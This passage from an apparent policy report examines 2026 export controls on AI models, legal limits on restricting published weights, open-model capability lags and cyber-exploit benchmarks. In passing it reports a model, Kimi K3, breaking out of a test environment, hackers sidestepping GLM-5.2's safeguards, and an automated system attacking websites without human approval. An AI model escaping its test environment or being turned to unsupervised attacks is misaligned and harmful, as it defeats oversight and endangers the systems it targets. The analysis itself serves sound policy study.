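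The final text may also differ from the draft. The South China Morning Post's *China brings in new export controls on hi-tech products amid US rivalry* reports that the final 2023 catalogue omitted a proposed entry on solar wafers. The 2026 draft includes wafer technology again.

### Beijing's reasons

The Commerce Ministry says the AI controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It warns that terrorists or other malicious groups could use AI-written malware against infrastructure, defence companies or government systems. It adds that other major economies have export controls and that China's are not aimed at any particular country.

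This explains the bans on malicious code and military agents better than it explains the licensing tests. A model's size is a poor guide to what it can do to a power grid, and its popularity is an even poorer one, but both are reasonable signs of commercial value. ChinaTalk accordingly sees the controls on leading models and chip design mainly as a way to protect intellectual property, although it notes that Xi Jinping has described such protection as part of national security. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, also gave a commercial reason in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), saying that the catalogue can stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced technology.

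The special treatment of open source has practical advantages for China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that open releases attract customers, investors and goodwill, and that companies without enough chips struggle to serve every user themselves. He wrote in August that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. The draft leans towards openness for weights and control over the methods behind them. It would also let officials tighten the rules later by making the automatic licence less automatic, without creating a new system.

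### Changes in what developers release

Some Chinese developers have become more careful. In November, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The reporters describe weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones, but give no test results to show how large the changes were.

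The timing of the changes suggests a link with the draft but is weak evidence that the draft caused them. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 came in August, two months before the draft. The government could still have influenced that release, because the Commerce Ministry had been consulting AI companies about export controls by July, according to a Financial Times report described in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

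Developers also had other reasons to act. Hackers had used DeepSeek's model in the campaign that CrowdStrike reported, and Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would become capable of real harm through their cyber abilities, and soon through their biological ones.

Alibaba's decision to keep its best model closed is the hardest to attribute to the draft, because the proposed rules favour publication and would give simplified treatment to an ordinary open release of a restricted model. Alibaba may have worried about misuse or stricter future rules. It also sells cloud services, and customers who want the full version of the model have to pay Alibaba to run it.

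## Whether published models can be restricted afterwards

China's draft export rules exclude technology that is already public, and US export law has had a similar exclusion for decades. To restrict a published model, a government therefore has to narrow that exclusion, use a different law, or act on the companies that host and run the model. US officials and lawmakers discussed several such measures in 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

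### The published exclusion

Under the EAR, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough, and the regulations then generally stop applying. An American laboratory can therefore end export control of its own weights by posting them publicly. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a practical reason why category 4E091 also left out open models: nobody can contain a model's worldwide distribution after publication.

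Some licences make the exclusion less certain. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* describes Kimi K3's licence, which lets anyone download and fine-tune the model but requires a separate agreement for high-revenue companies that resell it as a service. This is probably better seen as a restriction on one kind of business, since anyone can still get the file, but a government lawyer could call it a restriction on distribution.

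BIS wrote the exclusion and can narrow it. It already controls some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has also controlled files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The gun rule is the closest precedent for weights, because people want both kinds of file to use rather than to read. A similar exception for weights would mostly restrict American developers and platforms. Moonshot could still upload a model from Beijing to a Chinese site, but Hugging Face might need a licence to let foreign customers download it from its American servers.

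### Informational materials

Sanctions usually rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block dealings with foreign companies. But since 1988, Congress has barred presidents from using it to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials". The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and compact discs, and Congress added in 1994 that the exemption applies regardless of format.

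No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify. A developer would argue that the file is literally information. The government would answer that a model is a working product, more like a machine than a film. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok, partly because stopping the app would indirectly regulate the videos people shared on it. Those rulings are only a partial precedent for AI models, because models mostly produce new text instead of carrying other people's messages.

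Congress can bypass the exemption by passing a new law. In 2024 it barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. But the court relied on the personal data that the app could send to China, and a hospital that runs K3 on its own server doesn't have to send Moonshot any data.

### Bernstein and Junger

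Any such law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The main precedents come from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him two to one.

The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before speaking. The rules also gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no proper court review. The majority limited its ruling to source code and left open whether object code has the same protection. The ruling never became a binding precedent, because the court withdrew it that September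 to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing code, but the same chapter in electronic form might need a licence. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the export rules. The judges noted that code also makes a computer do things, and that national security can justify some limits on it. They sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had since changed.

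The January 2000 rules let people post encryption source code online without a licence if they sent officials the web address or a copy. Since 2021, most developers have had to do this only if their program uses non-standard cryptography. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the policy debates after these lawsuits settled that governments can control intangible code. That fairly describes the regulations, but the courts never settled how far such control can go.

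### Are weights speech?

Vagle, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unresolved. Published source code shows other programmers how to do something. Nobody writes weights by hand or can learn much by reading them, so they look more like object code. But researchers learn from weights by experimenting on them, and publishing them lets others check a result. A court might find this argument more persuasive for a university's model than for a company's product.

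Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them. In 2001 a third appeals court treated a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs as speech, but still upheld an order barring a magazine from posting it or linking to copies elsewhere. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

Moonshot probably could not claim First Amendment rights for what it does in China, but American platforms and users have First Amendment rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that had the post office withhold communist propaganda sent from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. An American researcher could argue that a ban on Chinese model weights interferes with the same right to receive information.

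Vagle thinks any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Judging by the objections in Bernstein's case, those protections would include clear criteria, a short deadline for decisions and prompt court review. The private letter that Anthropic received in June would be a poor template for such a system.

### Measures against Chinese models

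Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, a White House official accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations that generally can't receive US-controlled items without a licence. Moonshot denied relying on distillation.

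In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Whether a measure works depends on who has to obey it, for example whether it would bind a private hospital in Ohio that had already downloaded K3 when the government acted.

| Measure | Who would have to comply | Likely effect on the hospital |
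|---|---|---|
| Moonshot on the Entity List | Suppliers of US-controlled goods and technology | None on its existing copy |
| Sanctions on Moonshot | Americans who deal with the company | Could probably keep its copy, but not pay Moonshot for support |
| Liability for hosting | Platforms and cloud companies | Could keep its copy, but might lose rented servers and later versions |
| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and contractors | None, unless it does federal contract work |
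| General ban | Everyone in the United States | Would have to stop using the model |

Sources disagree about the effect of the Entity List. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) claims that an earlier plan to list several Chinese laboratories would have effectively barred US companies from using their models without a licence. ComplexDiscovery finds that a listing would mainly restrict what others can send to the developer. Zhipu's case supports the second view. BIS listed the company in January 2025, but Hugging Face's security team could still run Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own servers in July 2026.

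National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that a company can risk an export violation by how it uses a Chinese model. For example, an engineer who pastes controlled technical drawings into a chatbot hosted in China may be exporting them. Running the same model on an office server in Ohio sends nothing abroad.

Sanctions would go further than a listing because they restrict dealings with the company itself. An American cloud provider that needed Moonshot's agreement to resell K3 could no longer sign one. Sanctions would have less effect on a model like GLM-5.2, whose MIT licence already permits resale. Users of a model copied from another company's might also face claims from that company. ComplexDiscovery notes that unauthorised extraction could create intellectual-property risks for companies that use the result.

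### Platforms and cloud companies

Another proposal, mentioned in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. MacCarthy thinks restricting hosting could work even for models that are already published. He argues that criminals would have to get a dangerous model's weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a large cloud service, and that a US ban can cover both. He compares this to gun laws, which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

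His argument is strongest for very large models. The K3 repository is about 1.56 terabytes, and holding a file of that size in memory would take at least 20 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Renting them at $2 per chip an hour would cost about $29,000 a month. Few criminals own such hardware, and a cloud company that sells access to K3 certainly knows it. But a company that rents out empty servers may not know which model its customer has loaded. Small models don't need the cloud, and a foreign intelligence service can use servers and platforms outside the United States.

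A takedown also has to cover the modified copies that users upload. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and form the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review. Removing Qwen and all its derivatives would disrupt a large part of the platform, and would mostly affect people doing ordinary work.

### Restrictions on users

The US government can most easily restrict its own use of published models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that a Department of Homeland Security order already excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. On 20 November two House committees proposed extending such limits to other Chinese models and to federal contract work. They also want critical infrastructure operators to remove the models from sensitive functions, and want to ban the use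 of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them.

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Rural carriers kept buying the equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a network supplier may keep sending updates to its equipment, whereas Moonshot has no automatic connection to a downloaded copy of K3. But a model does get harder to replace once a company has fine-tuned it and built products around it.

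Uren (2026) writes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that the committees are vague about the specific security risks. They warn that ordinary evaluations may miss problems, but he points out that this could be true of any AI system. DoorDash, one of the companies the committees studied, told them it treats a model's inputs and outputs as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering, which are useful precautions whoever made the model.

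The administration has also discussed a milder measure, which would make companies announce on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Such a rule would cover Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer service. It would leave the models available but might embarrass companies into dropping them. It would be hard to enforce when a company runs a model privately or buys a product without knowing which model it uses.

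### A general ban

In early 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed the broadest restriction, a bill to ban importing AI models from China or exporting them there, including open-source models. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* objects that export controls would force developers to check who downloads an open model, which would destroy open access. People could still evade the checks by stealing models or using intermediaries, and the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

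In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology. A US ban on Chinese models would first need a way to decide which models count as Chinese. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its own model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and the K2 Think model from the United Arab Emirates is based on Qwen, which is also Chinese. A ban that covered both derived models would stop Americans from using some products of American and allied companies, but if it covered neither, companies could avoid it by doing some additional training on a Chinese model.

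A ban would be fairly easy to enforce against large companies, which have auditors, contracts and staff who might report a violation, but much less so against a person with a file on a private computer. It could also affect people outside the United States. If Hugging Face had to delete Qwen worldwide, a developer in Singapore would lose a convenient source of the model because of a US law.

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the US government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. As of November, according to the Hindustan Times, officials had still not carried out the threats they made in July. The two Republicans who led the House investigation will lose their committee chairmanships when Democrats take over the House in January, so their proposals may need new sponsors.

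### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Talk of a ban drew opposition from much of the American technology industry. On 22 July nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to cut off Chinese open-weight models, arguing that this would raise their costs and entrench a few large suppliers. Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a broader letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft organised it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Without mentioning China, the letter's signatories urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to expand access to computing power and shared training data.

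The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do, joined over the weekend. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic. Many had a commercial interest in the outcome, including Nvidia, the cloud companies and DoorDash, which uses Chinese models. OpenAI's support is more surprising because on 22 July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed it with Anthropic on the other side of the argument, though signing committed it to nothing.

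Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also argued that it would not address his main worry, an authoritarian government secretly training a powerful model for its own military.

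Amodei instead supports tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would also protect Anthropic from competition. Critics such as David Sacks warn that greater scrutiny of open models could also entrench the largest companies. Amodei would partly address this by exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, but a start-up that built a very capable model would still have to pass the tests.

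The two sides disagree more about timing than about a ban. The signatories accept that developers can't control weights after releasing them, but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei doubts that openness always favours defenders. In biology, for example, a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He has the better argument about timing, because nobody can withdraw a published model after it has caused harm. His position still requires tests good enough to justify blocking a release, and wrongly failing a harmless model would deprive people of something useful.

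### Before and after publication

Before publication, the government can restrict things the developer still needs, such as chips, rented computing power and access to models it might distil. These restrictions already seem to have some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* carries a Reuters report that Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. These safeguards don't affect the copies of GLM-5.2 that people already have.

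The United States could enforce a mandatory pre-release test more easily at home than in China. US officials had 11 days between K3's launch and the publication of its weights, but no American testing law could have stopped Moonshot from uploading them in Beijing. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. The Chinese government could itself stop a release under its draft export rules.

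After a model is published, restrictions work best on things that users still need from someone else. The Ohio hospital can keep its copy of K3, but it may want rented servers now and a corrected version next year. Limits on platforms or on dealings with Moonshot could make both harder to get. These limits may have less effect on an attacker, who may need only the old file.

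## How long restrictions delay the spread of a capability

Restricting access to an AI model delays the spread of its capabilities until someone else builds or obtains an equally capable model. The benefit of the delay depends largely on how defenders use it. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, the main benefit was the chance to fix software before attackers had anything similar.

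### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the delay by finding which older closed model a new open model matches. If an open model from June matches a closed one from February, the lag is four months. The research group Epoch AI does this for general ability. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, has examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a stronger open model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks at the lag in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

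| Estimate | What it counts | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best open model's overall score, averaged over January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Overall ability; cyber ability | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| AISI on recent open models | Short cyber tasks and simulated attacks on networks | 4 to 7 months |
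| Barry on GLM-5.3 | Epoch's index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they define a match differently. Epoch uses a lenient test. It re-estimates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these re-runs. If Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months. The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

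CAISI uses a statistical method from school testing, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the scale CAISI uses, every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model has an even chance. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report suggested a lag of only two months. Two of CAISI's benchmarks were not public, which makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for them. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its estimate of four months may also be too low.

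All these figures measure the age of the closed model that an open model has matched. They don't predict when open models will match today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Fable 5 had already reached 60. After an unusually large advance, catching up may take longer than the average lag. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had recorded, and that its figures don't show whether open models will repeat them.

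### From benchmark scores to actual harm

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had come close enough to Mythos to make restricting it pointless. A test the following month suggests that this was premature. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most serious outcome was for a model to run code of its own choosing on the target. K3 never managed this, while the best US models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

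But an attacker doesn't need the best model if the target is weak. The same researchers had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which may also be true of a small company but not of a real bank.

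Harm can begin well before an open model matches the frontier. A security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that within days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards. Open models can also make attacks cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attack run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models they roughly matched. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for each one with Claude, which may make up for a lower success rate.

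Harm can also come later than a benchmark suggests, because criminals still have to choose targets, set up servers and turn a break-in into money. By November at least one group had automated much of this. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes a system that Google found on an exposed server. The system compared website software before and after security fixes, worked out what had changed, and attacked sites that had not updated, without a person approving each attack. It used several language models, some running on the operator's own computers, so it is hard to link the attacks to the release of any particular model.

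### Reproducing Mythos's results with other models

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and could write code to exploit them. Other models come much closer to matching it at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

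After gaining access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both the model and much better methods for directing models, running them at scale and filtering their reports. Researchers at Epoch AI found the gain in discovery unclear because spending on the search had risen sharply at the same time, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki.

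Mythos Preview has a clearer advantage over Opus 4.8 in writing exploits than in finding flaws. In an Anthropic study described in The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*, researchers gave six Claude models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked them to work backwards to the flaws. Mythos triggered 14 of the flaws and Opus 4.8 triggered 11, but Mythos turned eight into working exploits and Opus 4.8 turned two. In a harder test on Windows, Mythos found 18 of 21 flaws and Opus 4.8 found 15, but only Mythos could use them to take full control of the machine.

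When another model "reproduces" a Mythos finding, it matters how much help it had. A fix points to the part of the program that was wrong, and the researchers who reproduced Amazon's results on Fable in June also knew what they were looking for. Finding the same flaw without such help is much harder. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which is faulty. A model that recognises the faulty one but also wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce about 500 false alarms to check.

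Open models have since made progress on exploits as well. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai had published that model's weights in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two studies used different flaws and conditions, so they don't show that the models are equally capable. But within half a year of Anthropic's announcement, at least one of Mythos's dangerous capabilities was available to anyone with enough chips.

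### How a capability spreads

A restricted capability spreads most simply when another laboratory develops it independently. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests with the companies' outer safeguards turned off, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 65.6% for Mythos, although Mythos did much better on exploits. Restricting one company's model may therefore delay the spread of a capability by only weeks if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

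Knowledge of particular flaws can spread this way too. A security researcher who reported a serious bug in an online shop in April learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. AI tools had led many people to the same bug, and some of them may not have reported it.

Distillation is faster than developing a capability independently, but it requires access to the model being copied. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its models. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 32 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of a 30-trillion-token training set. That is far too little to train a large model from scratch, but it could teach an existing model valuable skills. Anthropic's count comes from its own records and measures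 what the laboratories collected, not how much their models improved.

Kimi K3 may show the limits of distillation. The Decoder, an AI news site, suggests that distillation might explain why K3 is comparatively weak at exploits. Fable, the model Moonshot allegedly copied, blocks many requests for exploits, so K3 may not have had the answers it needed to learn from. But Moonshot's own training choices could explain this weakness equally well. If The Decoder is right, good filters on a hosted model slow down copying as well as direct misuse.

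Stealing the weights would reduce the lag to almost nothing, because the thief would have the original model and could remove its safeguards. A theft would not show up in any of the lag estimates, because they compare models that testers can use, and a foreign intelligence service would have little reason to let anyone test a stolen one. The same is true of a model that a government trains in secret, so the measured lag may overstate how far behind the most capable attackers are.

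Smuggled or rented chips help a laboratory gain a capability only by letting it train its own model, make more use of distilled data, or run a stolen model file. Chip controls could therefore affect every route.

### Have chip controls failed?

The American lead over China in AI has not clearly narrowed since US chip controls began in 2022. One might expect the lead to have grown if the controls were working, and a narrower lead can look like proof that they failed. Only CAISI compares the two countries directly, and it found that US models tend to lead Chinese ones by roughly eight months. AISI and Epoch compare open models with closed ones, and Chinese companies have not always made the best open model. AISI's estimate of the gap in cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while Epoch's estimate of the overall gap rose slightly, from an average of three months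 between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026.

Even a shrinking gap would not show whether the controls cause a delay, because it might have shrunk faster without them. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly 11 times the 5.8 × 10^24 that Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though it labels the OpenAI figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored slightly lower, at 148.2 points to 150.

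These numbers are consistent with restrictions having a large effect. Suppose better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given score by two-thirds each year. A laboratory with one-eleventh of the computing power would then be about 2.2 years behind, if nothing else differed. Moonshot was only about six months behind, so it must have made up the rest in other ways, such as more efficient methods, distillation or training aimed at the benchmarks. With as many chips as OpenAI, it might have been ahead. On the same assumption, doubling its computing power would have gained it about seven and a half months, nearly the whole lead that CAISI measures.

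The same numbers can also be consistent with the controls having only a small effect. If Moonshot could almost match GPT-5 with one-eleventh of the computing power, chips may matter much less than assumed in this calculation. The shortage may even have pushed Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods, which they then published. The controls are also not responsible for the entire difference in computing power. American laboratories had more money to spend on chips, and Moonshot would probably not have bought 11 times as many even if it had been allowed to.

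Chip export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but the public figures are consistent with a delay of anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year. The effect may grow, because the first rules were easy to get around and chips bought before a rule changes remain useful for years. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations, about 25 times as many as the largest Chinese training runs had used by October 2026. This estimate is speculative.

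Lag estimates also don't account for the computing power needed to run a model after training. A company with few chips may have an excellent model but be unable to run many copies, and the hackers who found K3 too expensive faced a similar limit. Chip controls could therefore reduce the scale of attacks even if they did little to delay the model.

### What a six-month delay is worth

Early access helps a software company write fixes, but hospitals and businesses still have to install them. ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* quotes a security manager who points out that customers don't install fixes any faster when the software's maker works faster. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches put the median time to finish installing a fix at 43 days, up from 32, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit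 Digital Vulnerabilities*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* reports that the ratings company Moody's found a median patching time of 107 days for flaws not known to be exploited and 87 days for those attackers were already using.

Suppose 10,000 hospitals use the same program. Its maker gets access to a restricted model on day 0 and publishes a fix on day 30. On day 180, attackers get an equally good model and quickly break into every hospital that hasn't installed the fix. If half of the hospitals still without the fix install it every m days, the share still vulnerable on day 180 is 0.5^(150/m).

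| How fast hospitals install the fix | Still vulnerable after a six-month delay | Still vulnerable after a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half every 43 days | About 890 | About 2,340 |
| Half every 107 days | About 3,780 | About 5,580 |
| Half every 365 days | About 7,520 | About 8,430 |
| The maker has no access and publishes no fix | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The delay protects more than 90% of the hospitals in the first case but only about a quarter in the third. The uncertainty about lags also matters most for the fast hospitals, because a lag two months shorter would leave more than twice as many of them exposed. Very short delays protect few hospitals, even in the fastest group. Z.ai held back the weights for only two weeks in its staged release of GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even if a fix had been ready on the first day, only about a fifth of the hospitals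 in the fastest group would have installed it by the end of those two weeks.

The example assumes that attackers strike all at once. If they instead do a steady amount of damage each month, a six-month delay spares every hospital six months of damage, even those that make no repairs.

A more serious problem is that the fix can help attackers. In Anthropic's study, Mythos Preview produced its first exploit within an hour of the Firefox fix becoming public, 18 days before the repaired version of the browser reached users. GLM-5.3, an open model, has since done similar work. If attackers in the example already had a model that could turn fixes into exploits, they could start on day 30, when all 10,000 hospitals were still vulnerable, and restricting the better model for longer would make little difference. The program's maker could do more to protect the hospitals by keeping the repaired code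 private until the update was ready and then installing it automatically.

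## What coordination between countries would require

Suppose the United States required developers to pass a safety test before publishing a model's weights, and an American laboratory's model failed. If a Chinese laboratory published an equally capable model a month later, anyone who wanted the American model could use the Chinese one instead. The American rule would have delayed access to such a model by only a month, and the American laboratory would have lost its users.

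If the United States and Japan refuse to sell a machine tool to a weapons factory but another country agrees, the factory still gets the tool. Export officials have long had this problem with physical goods. It is worse with AI model weights because one upload can supply everyone permanently, while a toolmaker has to supply each new buyer and may later agree to stop.

Few countries would have to agree. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance and China about 15%. An agreement between those two would cover most of the capacity to train the largest models, though smaller dangerous models could still come from elsewhere.

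### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The closest existing model for joint control is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that has coordinated export controls on conventional arms and dual-use items since the mid-1990s. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, counted 42 members at the end of 2017. They include the United States, Russia, India and nearly all EU countries, but not China.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep common lists of items and approve changes by consensus each December. Each government then writes the changes into its own law and decides on its own licences. This gives exporters in different member countries similar rules, but no central body enforces them. The arrangement cannot legally bind its members (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

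The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so Russia or any other member could block an entry on AI models. A country outside the group can adopt its lists, as Israel does, but China, which is also not a member, has its own export catalogue. A Wassenaar entry for model weights would therefore not bind China, which produces many of the strongest open models.

### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

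The group has already tried to control software that people can easily copy. During the Arab Spring, people learned that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. In 2013, Britain and France negotiated new entries on the group's control list, aimed at companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team, which sold governments tools for breaking into computers.

The text defined intrusion software as software designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract data or change how a program runs so that it follows outside instructions. The members controlled the products that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

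Security researchers objected because their work needs much of the same technology. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's email server and writes a short program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real. Under the US version of the controls, she might have needed a licence to send the program to the company, or even to show it to an Indian colleague at the next desk.

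BIS set out that version in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015). It proposed to require a licence for every destination except Canada and confirmed that the rule would cover commercial tools for testing a network's defences. It would also normally have refused licences for products that support zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The proposal drew 264 comments. Symantec and other security companies complained that the definition of intrusion software was broad enough to include ordinary protective software, which often changes how other programs run.

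BIS withdrew the proposal, but the United States could not change the common text alone. According to The Hill, every other member had already put the 2013 entry into national law. American negotiators failed to persuade the others to narrow it in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. The new text covers a narrower category, software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and excludes updates that a system's owner has authorised. The controls on technology no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", which The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) describes as exchanges of information to fix flaws or resolve incidents. The Texan could now send her program to Germany. SecurityWeek still considered the wording broad enough to harm legitimate research, and BIS's own version did not take effect until March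 2022.

This is a discouraging precedent for AI, mainly because the members took four years to correct one entry, while open models have recently trailed closed ones on hacking tasks by only four to seven months. The exemptions would also be hard to apply to weights. They depend on why people are sharing information, but a model that finds flaws for a defender will find them for anyone else who has the file. A similar exemption would work better for hosted access, because the provider can check who is asking.

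### A proposal modelled on nuclear inspections

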